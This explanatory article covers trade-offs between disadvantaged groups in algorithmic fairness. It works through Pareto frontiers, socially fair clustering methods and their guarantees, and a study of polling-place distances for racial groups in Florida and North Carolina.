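# When improving one disadvantaged group's outcome worsens another's: trade-offs in group fairness

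## What it means for one group's gain to be another's loss

Group fairness requires that decisions about people turn out about equally well, on average, for groups such as races, sexes or castes. It applies to courts, housing offices and universities as much as to software, though much of the mathematics comes from machine learning, where programs learn from past records to predict outcomes such as who will repay a loan. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, describe a typical case in which a university trains a program on past admissions decisions to score its applicants. The staff who made those decisions undervalued women, so the program also scores women too low. A simple repair is to add the same amount to every woman's score, with the amount set so that women and men are admitted at equal rates.

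But suppose the university has only 1,000 places, and many of the men who had barely been getting in come from a caste that universities long excluded. Some of the additional places for women may then come from that caste. We can often determine whether a different repair could have avoided this loss, but we need some terms to state the question precisely.

### Groups and their outcomes

A protected group consists of people who share an attribute, such as race or sex, and whom a law or a designer aims to protect from unfair treatment based on that attribute. Protected attributes vary from place to place. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine, including age, disability, race, sex and pregnancy. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit for detecting bias, includes caste among its examples. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared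 six international human-rights texts with American lending law and European employment law. Race and religion (or creed) appear in all eight, disability in five and age in four.

A disadvantaged group is a protected group that has historically had worse treatment or outcomes. Many protected groups have no such history, because the law usually protects everyone from discrimination on an attribute such as sex, men as well as women. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need not meet a higher standard of proof when they sue under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Some technical papers use the term differently. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defines a disadvantaged group as one with below-average results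 in the system under study, whatever its history.

One problem can involve several disadvantaged groups. Canada's *Employment Equity Act* (1995) aims to correct the disadvantage in employment experienced by four groups: women, Aboriginal peoples, persons with disabilities and members of visible minorities. The Act does not require employers to create new positions. An employer with a hundred posts and no plans to grow can therefore raise one group's share only by lowering everyone else's, and some of those people may belong to the other three groups.

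To see who gains and who loses, one needs a group outcome, a single number for how well a group fares. The Government of Canada's annual report on the Act gives a representation rate for each designated group, next to the group's availability in the labour market. With one number per group, any policy or program becomes a list. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, write the list for a classifier h, a program that sorts people into categories, as

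r(h) = (r₁(h), r₂(h), …, rₖ(h)),

where rₐ(h) is the average error that h makes on members of group a. Lower is better here; for a representation rate, higher usually is.

A group's outcome is an average, and someone has to decide what to average over. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie show. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

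### Three kinds of parity

Parity requires a chosen measure to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The choice of measure depends on the problem. Besides yes-or-no decisions about individuals, two kinds of problem come up often.

Clustering divides points, which here usually represent people, into k sets, each with one centre, such as the clinic or polling place that serves it. The usual aim is to keep people close to their centres. Allocation divides a limited stock of goods or places, such as shelter beds or university seats, among people who could all use them, so whatever one person receives is unavailable to the others.

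For yes-or-no decisions, write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who really does qualify (who would repay the loan, for example), and A for the person's group. Equal rates of favourable decisions, which the literature calls statistical or demographic parity, means that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.

Equal true-positive rates, or equal opportunity, looks only at the people who qualify:

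P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) is the same for every group a.

Two groups can have equal favourable rates but different true-positive rates. For example, a lender receives 100 loan applications from each group, and 50 applicants in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. The lender approves 40 from each group, choosing those who would repay first. Both groups have a favourable rate of 40%. But the lender has approved 40 of the 50 who would repay in the first group, a true-positive rate of 80%, and all 20 in the second, a rate of 100%.

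In clustering, the natural measure is a group's average cost, meaning the average distance from its members to their nearest centres. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020), as its name suggests, uses squared distances instead. *Fair clustering via equitable group representations* (2020) deliberately does not require average costs to be equal across groups, because a plan can meet that requirement trivially by giving every group a large cost. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly object that fairness research in general measures gaps between groups and ignores how well anyone is doing, which invites levelling down, where the better-off group does worse and nobody does better.

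### The frontier

A hypothetical town can afford only a few clinics and has four plans for where to put them. Three groups live there, all with a history of poor access to doctors. The entries are invented average distances to the nearest clinic, in kilometres, so smaller is better.

| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (today's) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
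| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Plan 3 dominates plan 2 because B travels 2 km less under plan 3, while A and C travel the same distance under both. On these numbers, there is no reason to choose plan 2. No plan on the list dominates plans 1, 3 or 4, because switching from any of them to another plan lengthens at least one group's trip. Those three plans form the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no group can gain unless another loses.

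Now say the town moves from plan 1 to plan 2 to help A. A's trip gets 4 km shorter and B's gets 3 km longer. Two of B's three extra kilometres are an avoidable conflict, meaning a loss that another available solution, here plan 3, would have spared without making any other group worse off. The remaining kilometre is unavoidable if A is to gain at all, because every plan on the list that shortens A's trip lengthens B's by at least 1 km.

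A loss is unavoidable only relative to the list of plans being compared. A fifth plan with one more clinic might give distances of 2, 4 and 5, and then B's last kilometre would be avoidable too. Likewise, in the definition that Martinez and colleagues use, a classifier on the frontier does "no unnecessary harm" only compared with the other classifiers in the family under consideration, and a richer family may contain a better one.

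Real problems usually offer a continuum of solutions, so the frontier becomes a curve or a surface. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies a two-group prediction problem in which one group's error strictly falls along the frontier as the other's strictly rises, so each error level for the first group corresponds to exactly one for the second. Once a solution is on such a curve, no other solution using the same data and the same family of models can reduce both groups' errors.

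Many solutions are not on the frontier. A common way to make a program fairer is to add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, did this with models that predict employment from American survey data, using men and women as the two groups and penalising different treatment of similar people. They varied the strength of the penalty on three samples of the data. On all three, the models moved well away from the frontier, so other models of the same kind had lower error for one group without higher error for the other.

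### Why two groups are too few

Fairness research usually considers one advantaged group and one disadvantaged group. With only these two groups, any loss that comes with helping the disadvantaged group must fall on the advantaged group, and many people will see such a loss as acceptable or even as the goal.

With only two groups, there also seems to be no need to choose between narrowing the gap and helping the worst-off group. Martinez and colleagues note that both goals lead to the same solution on a two-group frontier. With three groups they can lead to different solutions, as in the town with the clinics. Plan 1 has the smallest gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, 2 km, but its worst-served group travels 6 km. Plan 3 has a gap of 3 km, but no group's average exceeds 5 km. Minimax, the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, selects plan 3, while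 a rule based only on the gap selects plan 1. A plan that put all three groups at 6 km would have no gap, but plan 1 would dominate it.

The data in most studies cannot show a conflict among disadvantaged groups. COMPAS, a widely used dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores for their risk of reoffending, records six racial categories. Simson and colleagues found 59 publications that described their handling of race in enough detail to reconstruct it. Of these, 53 had reduced race to two groups, by either discarding defendants or combining categories, and only one had kept the data unchanged. The other 58 had no separate group for Native Americans, so their analyses could not have shown whether a remedy helped Black defendants at the expense of Native American ones.

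Merging groups also changes what a remedy achieves. In predictions of reoffending reported in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), enforcing fairness between white and non-white people brought the two groups' averages closer, but gaps remained between the sexes and among the ethnic groups within "non-white". Dropping groups can make the problem seem to disappear without any remedy. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) includes a test on American survey data that keeps only the two largest groups, White and Black. On two of the datasets, ordinary models with no fairness correction were then within 0.01 of parity.

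### Losing and falling behind

Suppose employers hire 20% of the applicants from each of two disadvantaged groups, and a new scheme raises the first group's rate to 30%. If the second group's rate drops to 15%, that group has lost in absolute terms. If its rate stays at 20%, it has only fallen behind the first group, whose rate is now 10 percentage points higher.

Many studies measure only the gap between groups, so they report harm whether the disadvantaged group does worse or the other group does better. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested how repairing fairness on one attribute affects fairness on another, for example how a repair for race affects the gap between the sexes. They count a wider gap as a decrease in fairness. That gap would widen if women's outcomes got worse, but also if men's improved and women's stayed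 the same. Measuring only the gap can also make a change look like an improvement when both groups do worse, because the gap can still narrow.

Falling behind another group is sometimes a real injury. If the two groups later compete for the same promotions, a head start for one may well turn into an absolute loss for the other a few years later. It is harder to see what group B loses when group A's trip to a clinic gets shorter and B's stays the same. In either case, readers should know whether a study found a relative or an absolute loss. An absolute loss also has to be measured against a baseline, either what the group had before the remedy or what it would have had without it.

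### Where conflicts come from

Conflict is plainest when the number of places or goods is fixed. If a group's outcome is the number of places it gets, every way of filling all the places is on the frontier, and any group's gain is another's loss. In an online advertising example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), women's benefit rose and men's fell when a platform had to satisfy a fairness requirement while showing the same total number of high-stakes advertisements. But counting places is not always the right measure. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, stress that groups respond differently to the same service. A fixed stock of services can therefore do more or less good in total depending on who gets what, so some losses under scarcity may be avoidable.

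A conflict can also be a side effect of the method, as with the penalties that Tanji and colleagues studied. Another example is reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others to balance, say, the sexes. Chen and colleagues point out that choosing new weights to balance a second attribute can undermine the balance on the first. Losses of this kind are the first to check when looking for an avoidable conflict, but showing that a conflict is avoidable still requires producing a better solution.

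Conflicts can also arise when groups must share a choice, such as the same few clinics or one predictive model, because what suits one group best may suit another badly. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, used one model to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age, and compared it with a baseline that guessed the average income for everybody. A standard rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from what each group could have had with its own model, gave the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement over the baseline. It left the white group worse off than the baseline, by 74% of what that group could have gained. A different rule gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. Switching to the second rule spares white workers any loss against the baseline but reduces non-white workers' share of their possible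 improvement by 25 percentage points, so the conflict between the two rules is unavoidable by the definition above.

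## Three groups and too few centres

A town deciding where to open a few clinics is solving a clustering problem. Each clinic is a centre, and the people who go there form its cluster. The number of centres, k, is usually fixed in advance. In *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering*, Ghadiri, Singh and Vempala (2022) distinguish the three standard versions by what they minimise. k-median minimises the average distance from a person to the nearest centre. k-means minimises the average squared distance, so one person 10 km away counts as much as 100 people 1 km away. k-center minimises the largest distance anyone has to travel.

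The k-median and k-means objectives take no account of groups. They average over the whole population, so a large group affects the result more than a small one. Moving a centre towards one group may take it farther from another.

### One site on a road

Suppose 100 people from an advantaged group A live at kilometre 0 of a straight road, 20 people from a disadvantaged group B live at kilometre 4, and 10 people from a disadvantaged group C live at kilometre 10. The town can afford one site. The distances below are in kilometres.

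| Position of the site | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance | Total for all 130 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (k-median) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 180 |
| 1.4 (k-means) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 277 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 460 |
| 5 (k-center and minimax) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 570 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1,120 |

k-median puts the site next to group A, because each kilometre away from A adds 100 km to A's total and saves at most 30 km for B and C together. Moving the site from 0 to 4 helps both disadvantaged groups, and only A loses. Beyond kilometre 4, every kilometre that C gains costs B a kilometre. All positions from 0 to 10 are on the frontier, so with one site this conflict between B and C is unavoidable.

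Minimax puts the site at kilometre 5, where A and C both travel 5 km. B travels 3 km less than with the site at 0 but 1 km more than with the site at 4, so whether B has lost anything depends on the baseline. Moving the site from 4 to 5 adds 120 km of total travel for A and B and saves 10 km for C. Minimax still favours the move because it compares group averages, regardless of how many people are in each group. A planner who cares about both disadvantaged groups could reasonably choose 4.

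B's location does not affect the minimax answer. If B lived at kilometre 1, the site would still be at kilometre 5, and B would have to travel 4 km. Parity does not help either, because no point on the map is equally far from all three groups.

With two sites, some people still have to travel, but with three, each group has one where it lives and the conflict disappears. Three sites are enough here only because each group lives in a single place. A town with three groups living in dozens of neighbourhoods may have thirty clinics and still have to choose which group's neighbourhood gets the next one. If the groups lived side by side in the same proportions everywhere, even a single clinic would be equally far from each group on average.

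### Socially fair clustering

In 2020 two papers, *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* and *Fair clustering via equitable group representations*, independently proposed applying minimax to clustering. For groups A₁, …, Aₘ and a set of centres C, the k-means version minimises

Φ(C) = maxⱼ (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ d(p, C)², summing over the people p in Aⱼ,

where d(p, C) is the distance from p to the nearest centre. The k-median version uses plain distances. Makarychev and Vakilian (2021), in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering*, point out that the same objective had appeared in 2010 under the name of robust clustering. There a planner faces several possible scenarios and wants one set of sites that works tolerably in all of them. Makarychev and Vakilian also let the groups overlap, so that someone who belongs to two disadvantaged groups counts towards both averages.

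The usual way to solve k-means is Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates between assigning people to centres and moving each centre to the mean of its cluster. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* changes only the second part. The resulting algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, works as follows:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example at random.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Keeping these clusters fixed, move the k centres to the positions that make the largest group average as small as possible.
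4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

Step 3 considers all the clusters at once, so a group can do worse in one cluster if it does better in another.

### Why two groups usually end up equal

Take the members of group A who are in one cluster. If there are n of them and their mean position is μ, the sum of their squared distances to a centre c is

(sum of their squared distances to μ) + n‖c − μ‖².

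The first term does not depend on c, so A's cost in this cluster depends only on how far the centre is from A's mean, and the same holds for B. If a centre is off the straight line between the two means, moving it onto that line can bring it closer to both, so the best centre is always on the line.

A single number γ between 0 and 1 then sets all k centres. In cluster i, let l be the distance between the two means, α the fraction of A's members who are in the cluster and β the fraction of B's. The centre should be at a distance of

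x = (1 − γ)βl / (γα + (1 − γ)β)

from A's mean. At γ = 0 every centre is at B's mean, and at γ = 1 every centre is at A's. As γ rises, A's average cost falls and B's rises. If the two costs cross, the crossing point is the minimax solution, and the groups have equal costs there. Fair-Lloyd finds it by a line search over γ.

Sometimes the costs do not cross, because one group has the higher cost even when every centre is at that group's mean in its cluster. The algorithm then leaves the centres there, and the gap remains. The worse-off group's cost is already as low as these clusters allow, so equal costs would require making the other group worse off, which is levelling down.

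With three or more groups, equal costs are less certain. The best centres are weighted averages of the group means. Typically some groups tie for the highest cost, and any group with a lower cost gets no weight. In the road example, A and C each get half the weight at the kilometre 5 site, and B gets none.

The problem in step 3 is still convex with more groups, so standard methods such as gradient descent can solve it. The paper's experiments used a faster heuristic. It starts with equal weights and in each round reduces the weights of the groups doing better than the worst-off one. On the road, equal weights put the site at kilometre 4.7, where C is worst off. The next round cuts B's weight from 33% to 14% and raises C's to 47%, which moves the site to 5.3. Now A is worst off, so weight shifts back towards A, and the site settles near 5.

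For fixed clusters, the solution to step 3 is on the frontier, even with many groups. But Fair-Lloyd, like Lloyd's algorithm, guarantees only a local optimum, so a different set of clusters might be better for every group. Some of a group's loss could then be avoidable.

An example in *Fair clustering via equitable group representations* shows how bad a local optimum can be for a different method, which moves one centre at a time and accepts a move only if it improves the worst-off group's outcome. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that two distant villages each have 100 people in the middle and one person 1 km outside. Group 1 consists of the outlying person from the first village and the 100 people in the middle of the second. Group 2 consists of everyone else. Each village has a clinic at the outlying person's house, so both groups travel about 1 km on average.

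Moving the first clinic to the middle of its village would reduce group 2's average to zero. But group 1's outlying member would then have to travel 1 km, which would raise group 1's average slightly, so the method rejects the move. It rejects the corresponding move in the second village for the same reason. If both clinics moved, each group's average would be about 10 metres. The two groups appear to conflict only because the method tests one move at a time.

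### The linear-programming method

*Fair clustering via equitable group representations* also gives a method that considers all the sites together. Let yᵥ be 1 if the town opens site v and 0 otherwise, and let zᵤᵥ be 1 if person u uses site v. The method minimises a number λ subject to four conditions:

- each person uses one site, so Σᵥ zᵤᵥ = 1;
- people use only open sites, so zᵤᵥ ≤ yᵥ;
- at most k sites open, so Σᵥ yᵥ ≤ k;
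- no group's average distance exceeds λ.

If the variables must be whole numbers, this is the original problem and just as hard. Allowing fractions turns it into a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but the solution may include a fraction of a clinic, such as two-thirds.

That is a serious problem when there are fewer centres than groups. Say each of three groups lives in its own town, all the towns are 30 km apart, and there is money for two sites. The linear program opens two-thirds of a site in each town and sends a third of each person elsewhere, for an average of 10 km in every group. In any real plan, one town has no site and its group travels 30 km. The planner has to choose which town that is, and the fractional solution doesn't show that choice. In general, with m groups and m − 1 centres, the true optimum can be m times the linear program's value.

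The paper uses a procedure called filtering to turn fractions into real sites. Rᵤ is person u's average distance in the fractional solution, and ε is a chosen number between 0 and 1. The procedure opens a site at the person with the smallest Rᵤ, removes every person v within 2Rᵥ/ε of that site, and repeats with those who remain. Every person v therefore ends up within 2Rᵥ/ε of a site. Each new site also has a region around it that overlaps no other and contains at least 1 − ε of a fractional site, so the procedure opens at most k/(1 − ε) sites. With ε = ½, the town needs up to twice as many sites as planned, and no group's average is more than four times the optimal λ. The distance bound holds for each person, so it holds for any number of groups.

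A randomised version opens exactly k sites and keeps each group's expected average distance below 4λ. But a group's actual distance can be much larger than its expected distance. If the three towns drew lots for the two sites, each group would expect to travel 10 km, yet one would end up travelling 30 km.

A group whose members live far apart will have a high average distance wherever the centres are, so minimax may draw the centres towards it and away from a compact group. The paper therefore also proposes a relative measure, which divides each group's average distance by what it would be if the group had all k centres to itself.

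Whether a clustering needs correcting can depend on how unfairness is measured. On samples of 150 women and 150 men from American census records, standard k-median with three centres left women with an average distance to their nearest centre 9% higher than men's. But women's average distance was only 2.2% above what it could have been with three centres of their own, and men's was 2.6% above, so by this relative measure the clustering was already close to fair. Using local search to minimise the larger of the two groups' average distances reduced women's by 1.3% and raised men's by 2.9%.

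### Guarantees and the number of groups

Finding the best centres is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for every large input. Researchers therefore prove approximation guarantees, which cap the worst-off group's cost at a multiple of the lowest possible.

The simplest method with a guarantee is to weight each person by one divided by the size of their group and then run an ordinary clustering algorithm. This minimises the sum of the group averages. With m groups, the largest average is never more than the sum, and the sum is never more than m times the largest, so an algorithm with a guarantee of c for ordinary clustering has a guarantee of mc here. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* cites an ordinary k-means algorithm with c of about 6.36, which gives about 12.7 for two groups and 19.1 for three. In the road example, the weighted k-median method does far better than its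 guarantee, placing the site at 4, where C travels 6 km instead of the minimax 5.

Makarychev and Vakilian reduced the dependence on m from linear to log m / log log m. They added conditions to the linear program that forbid sending anyone, even fractionally, to an implausibly distant site. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, an earlier hardness result implies that no fast algorithm using exactly k centres can do better by more than a constant factor. The function log m / log log m grows very slowly, increasing by less than half when the number of groups goes from a thousand to a million. But the guarantee contains an unspecified constant, so it is of little use for comparing three groups with four.

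Goyal and Jaiswal (2021), in *Tight FPT Approximation for Socially Fair Clustering*, removed the number of groups from the guarantee. Their algorithm first finds a larger set of centres that is nearly optimal for the worst-off group, then tries every way of choosing k of them. The worst-off group's cost is at most slightly over 3 times the optimum for k-median and 9 times for k-means. The running time grows exponentially with k, so the algorithm is practical for a handful of clinics but not for hundreds.

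Ghadiri and colleagues allow a few extra centres. Without the conditions on group averages, the last linear program in their method would have a solution with k whole centres. Each of the m group conditions can add at most one centre to the solution. The method opens every centre that appears in the solution, even fractionally, so it opens at most k + m. The worst-off group's cost is then at most 5 + 2√6 (about 9.9) times the optimum for k centres in k-median, and at most about 98 times in k-means.

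A city with 200 polling places and three groups may be able to afford three more. In the road example, k + m is 4, enough to give every group its own site and avoid the conflict. The guarantee is therefore least informative when centres are scarcest. Ghadiri and colleagues can also reduce the number of centres to exactly k, but the running time grows rapidly with the number of groups.

| Method | Centres | Worst-off group's cost, as a multiple of the optimum (k-median) | Running time |
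| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighting by group size | k | a constant times m | polynomial |
| Filtering, in *Fair clustering via equitable group representations* | k/(1 − ε) | 2/ε | polynomial |
| Makarychev and Vakilian | k | a constant times log m / log log m | polynomial |
| Goyal and Jaiswal | k | 3 + ε | exponential in k |
| Ghadiri and colleagues | k + m | 9.9 | polynomial |
| Ghadiri and colleagues | k | 9.9 + ε | exponent grows with m² |

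If the number of centres is not fixed, the problem becomes facility location, in which each new site has a cost. *Fair clustering via equitable group representations* divides that cost equally among all residents and minimises the total travel and opening costs of the group with the highest total. Its algorithm finds a solution with at most 4 times the optimal value for any number of groups.

All these guarantees concern the worst-off group. Suppose an algorithm makes group B travel 4 km when it could travel 1 km, while the worst-off group travels 5 km either way. The solution is minimax even though B travels 3 km farther than necessary, and none of the guarantees rules this out.

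### What happened on real data

The experiments in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* used three datasets. Adult has 48,842 American census records, grouped by sex and, separately, into five racial categories. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 13,232 photographs of celebrities, grouped by sex. Credit has 30,000 records of credit-card clients, grouped into higher and lower education. The distances measure how much a person's record differs from the centre that summarises it, so a large distance means the centre represents that person poorly. Both algorithms started from the same 200 random sets of centres.

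| Dataset | Group with the higher cost under Lloyd's algorithm | Largest gap under Lloyd's algorithm | Gap under Fair-Lloyd | Largest rise in the whole population's average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | women | 15% | none | 2.2% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | women | 11% | 0.4% to 1% | 4.1% |
| Credit | lower education | 12% | none | 0.3% |

Fair-Lloyd took 4% to 8% longer to run. With two groups, then, the method nearly always reached equality at a small overall cost.

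The differences by race were much larger. Under Lloyd's algorithm, the average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people was up to four times that for white people. Fair-Lloyd equalised the cost for all five groups only as the number of clusters increased. A likely reason is that when there are few centres, moving them cannot do much for a group whose members differ widely from one another, but when there are many, some can be placed near that group's members.

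The paper reports the five-group result as the largest ratio between any two groups. This doesn't show whether Black or Native American people, whose costs also had to meet the common level, did better or worse than before.

Ghadiri and colleagues leave a similar gap. They tested their k-median algorithms on the first 500 records of Credit, Adult and COMPAS, and both the k + m version and the version with exactly k centres outperformed earlier methods. With two groups, the k + m version needed only one extra centre. For the five racial groups in Adult, they plotted only the highest and lowest group costs to keep the charts readable, so a loss to one of the three groups in between would not appear.

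The size of a group also matters. In another test in *Fair clustering via equitable group representations*, samples of a Portuguese bank's customers contained 50 married and 250 single people. Under standard k-median with three centres, the average distance to the nearest centre was 948 for married people and 665 for single people. Local search for the minimax solution reduced the married group's average by 21% and raised the single group's by 11%. With 150 people in each group, single people had the higher average, and the same method reduced it by only 1.7% while raising married people's by 5.2%. Standard clustering represented the married group worst when that group was small, so the minimax solution could improve its average more.

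### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods combine the worst-off group's average distance with other aims. In *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025) score each group on both its average distance and how far its share of each cluster departs from its share of the population. They minimise either the worst-off group's score (which they call the Rawlsian objective) or the sum of the groups' scores (the utilitarian objective).

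If only distance counts, the Rawlsian objective is the same as socially fair clustering and places the site at 5 on the road. The utilitarian objective places it at 4, because it weights a kilometre equally for every group, and moving the site beyond 4 makes two groups worse off and only one better off. The Rawlsian objective therefore settles the dispute between B and C in C's favour, and the utilitarian objective settles it in B's.

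The Rawlsian algorithm takes the centres from any socially fair algorithm and uses a linear program to assign people to them, sometimes to a centre that isn't their nearest. If the first algorithm has a guarantee of α, the whole procedure has a guarantee of 2 + α for k-median, plus a small term that shrinks as the population grows. If α depends on the number of groups, so does the guarantee for the whole procedure. In tests with two groups and between 4 and 15 centres, the Rawlsian algorithm had a lower worst-group score than standard k-means, socially fair k-means and an earlier method that limits the total clustering cost.

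Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, add a penalty to the ordinary k-means objective. In its simplest form, their method minimises

(average squared distance for everyone) + λ × (average squared distance for the worst-off group).

At each step, the method moves the centres a little towards both the overall cluster means and the worst-off group's means. A planner can choose a compromise between the two by setting λ. On the road, λ = 0.25 puts the site at 3.1, and any λ above about 0.72 puts it at the minimax position, 5.

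With this penalty, the objective falls whenever any group's cost falls and no other group's rises, so its global minimum must be on the frontier, although an iterative method may stop at a local minimum. Penalties on the gap between groups, by contrast, can push a solution off the frontier. On four datasets, Karra and colleagues found a lower overall k-means cost than Fair-Lloyd's with a similar cost for the worst-off group, and on Adult the worst-off group also had a lower cost.

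The full version of UniFair also rewards keeping each group away from the borders between clusters, because a small change in the data can move someone near a border to a different centre. Giving more weight to this aim sometimes slightly raised the worst-off group's cost. All the datasets in these tests had only two groups, divided by sex or marital status in the four tables of personal records.

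## Choosing polling places in Florida and North Carolina

On Election Day, voters in Florida and North Carolina must use the polling place for their precinct, the smallest unit of an electoral district. The choice of building therefore determines how far each voter travels. In *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026) estimate that an extra mile makes people 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to vote in person, although some vote by mail instead.

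In *Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities*, Abbasi, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2022) applied socially fair clustering to the sites that both states used in the 2020 general election. They report average distances for eight racial groups in each state, under the real sites and several alternatives. These tables show whether any particular group ended up worse off, whereas the experiments in the previous section often gave only the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups.

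### The voters and the two outcomes

Public voting rolls give the addresses and race of 15.1 million voters in Florida and 7.3 million in North Carolina. Abbasi and colleagues dropped voters whose home or polling place they could not map, which left 11.8 million and 5.3 million and hardly changed the racial make-up. In the North Carolina data, 64% of voters are white, 21% are Black and 0.6% are American Indian. The smallest group, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, has about 265 people, but under minimax its average counts as much as the average for the 3.4 million white voters.

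Each group has two outcomes: straight-line distance to the polling place and load, the number of voters who share the site. Load is a proxy for waiting time.

Load is a poor substitute for waiting time, because two sites with the same number of voters can have different numbers of machines and staff. *Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times* (2019) used smartphone data and found large racial differences in waits that the number of registered voters per site did little to explain. Black voters in Florida had the lowest average load of any group in the state, but they may not have had the shortest waits.

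### Which group is worst off

Because a mile may be a short trip in the countryside but a long one in a city, Abbasi and colleagues divided each voter's distance to the polls by the distance to the nearest school or library. A ratio of 1 means the polls are as close as the nearest school or library. They also tried dividing by the median distance to other voters in the same precinct, which is small in densely populated places.

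| Measure | Florida, worst off | Florida, best off | North Carolina, worst off | North Carolina, best off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean miles | white (1.26) | Black (0.87) | American Indian (1.97) | Asian (1.23) |
| Mean ratio to nearest school or library | multiracial (2.02) | white (1.65) | Black (1.95) | white (1.69) |
| Median ratio to nearest school or library | Hispanic (1.26) | white (1.09) | Asian (1.07) | American Indian (1.00) |
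| Mean ratio to distance between voters | Hispanic (1.35) | American Indian (1.15) | Asian (1.21) | American Indian (0.92) |
| Mean load | Asian and Pacific Islander (4,903) | Black (4,160) | Asian (4,204) | American Indian (2,751) |

White voters in Florida travel furthest in miles but least relative to schools and libraries. American Indian voters in North Carolina are worst off in miles and best off on three of the other four measures. (Abbasi and colleagues write that Black voters have the highest mean school ratio in both states, but in their Florida figures multiracial voters are slightly higher, at 2.02 against 1.98.)

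Switching from the mean to the median also changes the ranking. Someone who lives 100 yards from a school and half a mile from the polls has a ratio of nearly 9, and a few such people can raise a group's mean a lot. In North Carolina, Black voters' mean ratio is 0.26 higher than white voters', but their median ratio is only 0.04 higher.

Abbasi and colleagues prefer the median school ratio because it compares the trip to the polls with trips that people make anyway. Bagwe and colleagues provide some support for adjusting distances, since they found that an extra mile had two to three times the effect on people who lived closest to their polling place. But a group that lives far from both schools and polling places can have a ratio of 1 and still face a long trip. The median American Indian voter in North Carolina lives 1.54 miles from the polls, and that trip is no easier for someone without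 a car just because the school is also far away.

The choice of measure also determines which group minimax protects. The algorithms in this study minimise miles. In Florida, white voters have the highest average distance in miles, so minimax would allow longer trips for Black and Hispanic voters if that shortened white voters' trips. In North Carolina, it protects American Indian voters. With the mean school ratio, it would protect Black voters instead.

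### How the algorithms choose sites

The main method, fair k-median, is the linear program from *Fair clustering via equitable group representations*, which looks for the k sites that minimize the worst-off group's average distance to a polling place. The program needs a variable for each pairing of a voter with a possible site, which is far too many for a whole state. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ran it on a coreset, a small weighted sample chosen so that, for any set of k sites, the average distance in the sample is close to the true average.

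They built a separate coreset for each racial group by roughly clustering its voters, then sampling them with probabilities that depended on their distance from the rough centres. If the estimate for every group is within 10% of the truth, the estimate for the worst-off group is too. A single sample of the whole state would not give this assurance, because it might contain very few members of the smallest groups.

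Fair k-median doesn't limit the number of voters per site, so a second version adds a cap. It starts with the fair k-median solution and splits any site that exceeds the cap. With a cap of 4,000, for example, a site with 10,000 voters becomes three. Each new site goes to the location of whichever of its voters is closest to the old site. Its other voters were at least that far from the old site, so nobody's distance more than doubles. The number of sites also at most doubles.

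Abbasi and colleagues also tested k-center, with and without a cap. This method minimizes only the longest individual trip and ignores race. The capped version, balanced k-center, adds no sites.

The possible sites in the realistic tests of fair k-median were schools, libraries and existing polling places. A best-case test also allowed any voter's home.

### Which groups ended up further away

The table gives mean distances in miles for the main groups. The balanced k-center figures assume a cap of 1.5 times the average load.

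| Group | 2020 sites | Fair k-median | k-center | Balanced k-center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, white | 1.26 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 2.24 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Florida, Black | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| Florida, Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| Florida, American Indian | 1.24 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| North Carolina, white | 1.69 | 1.33 | 1.76 | 2.48 |
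| North Carolina, Black | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 2.41 |
| North Carolina, Asian | 1.23 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.93 |
| North Carolina, American Indian | 1.97 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 3.24 |

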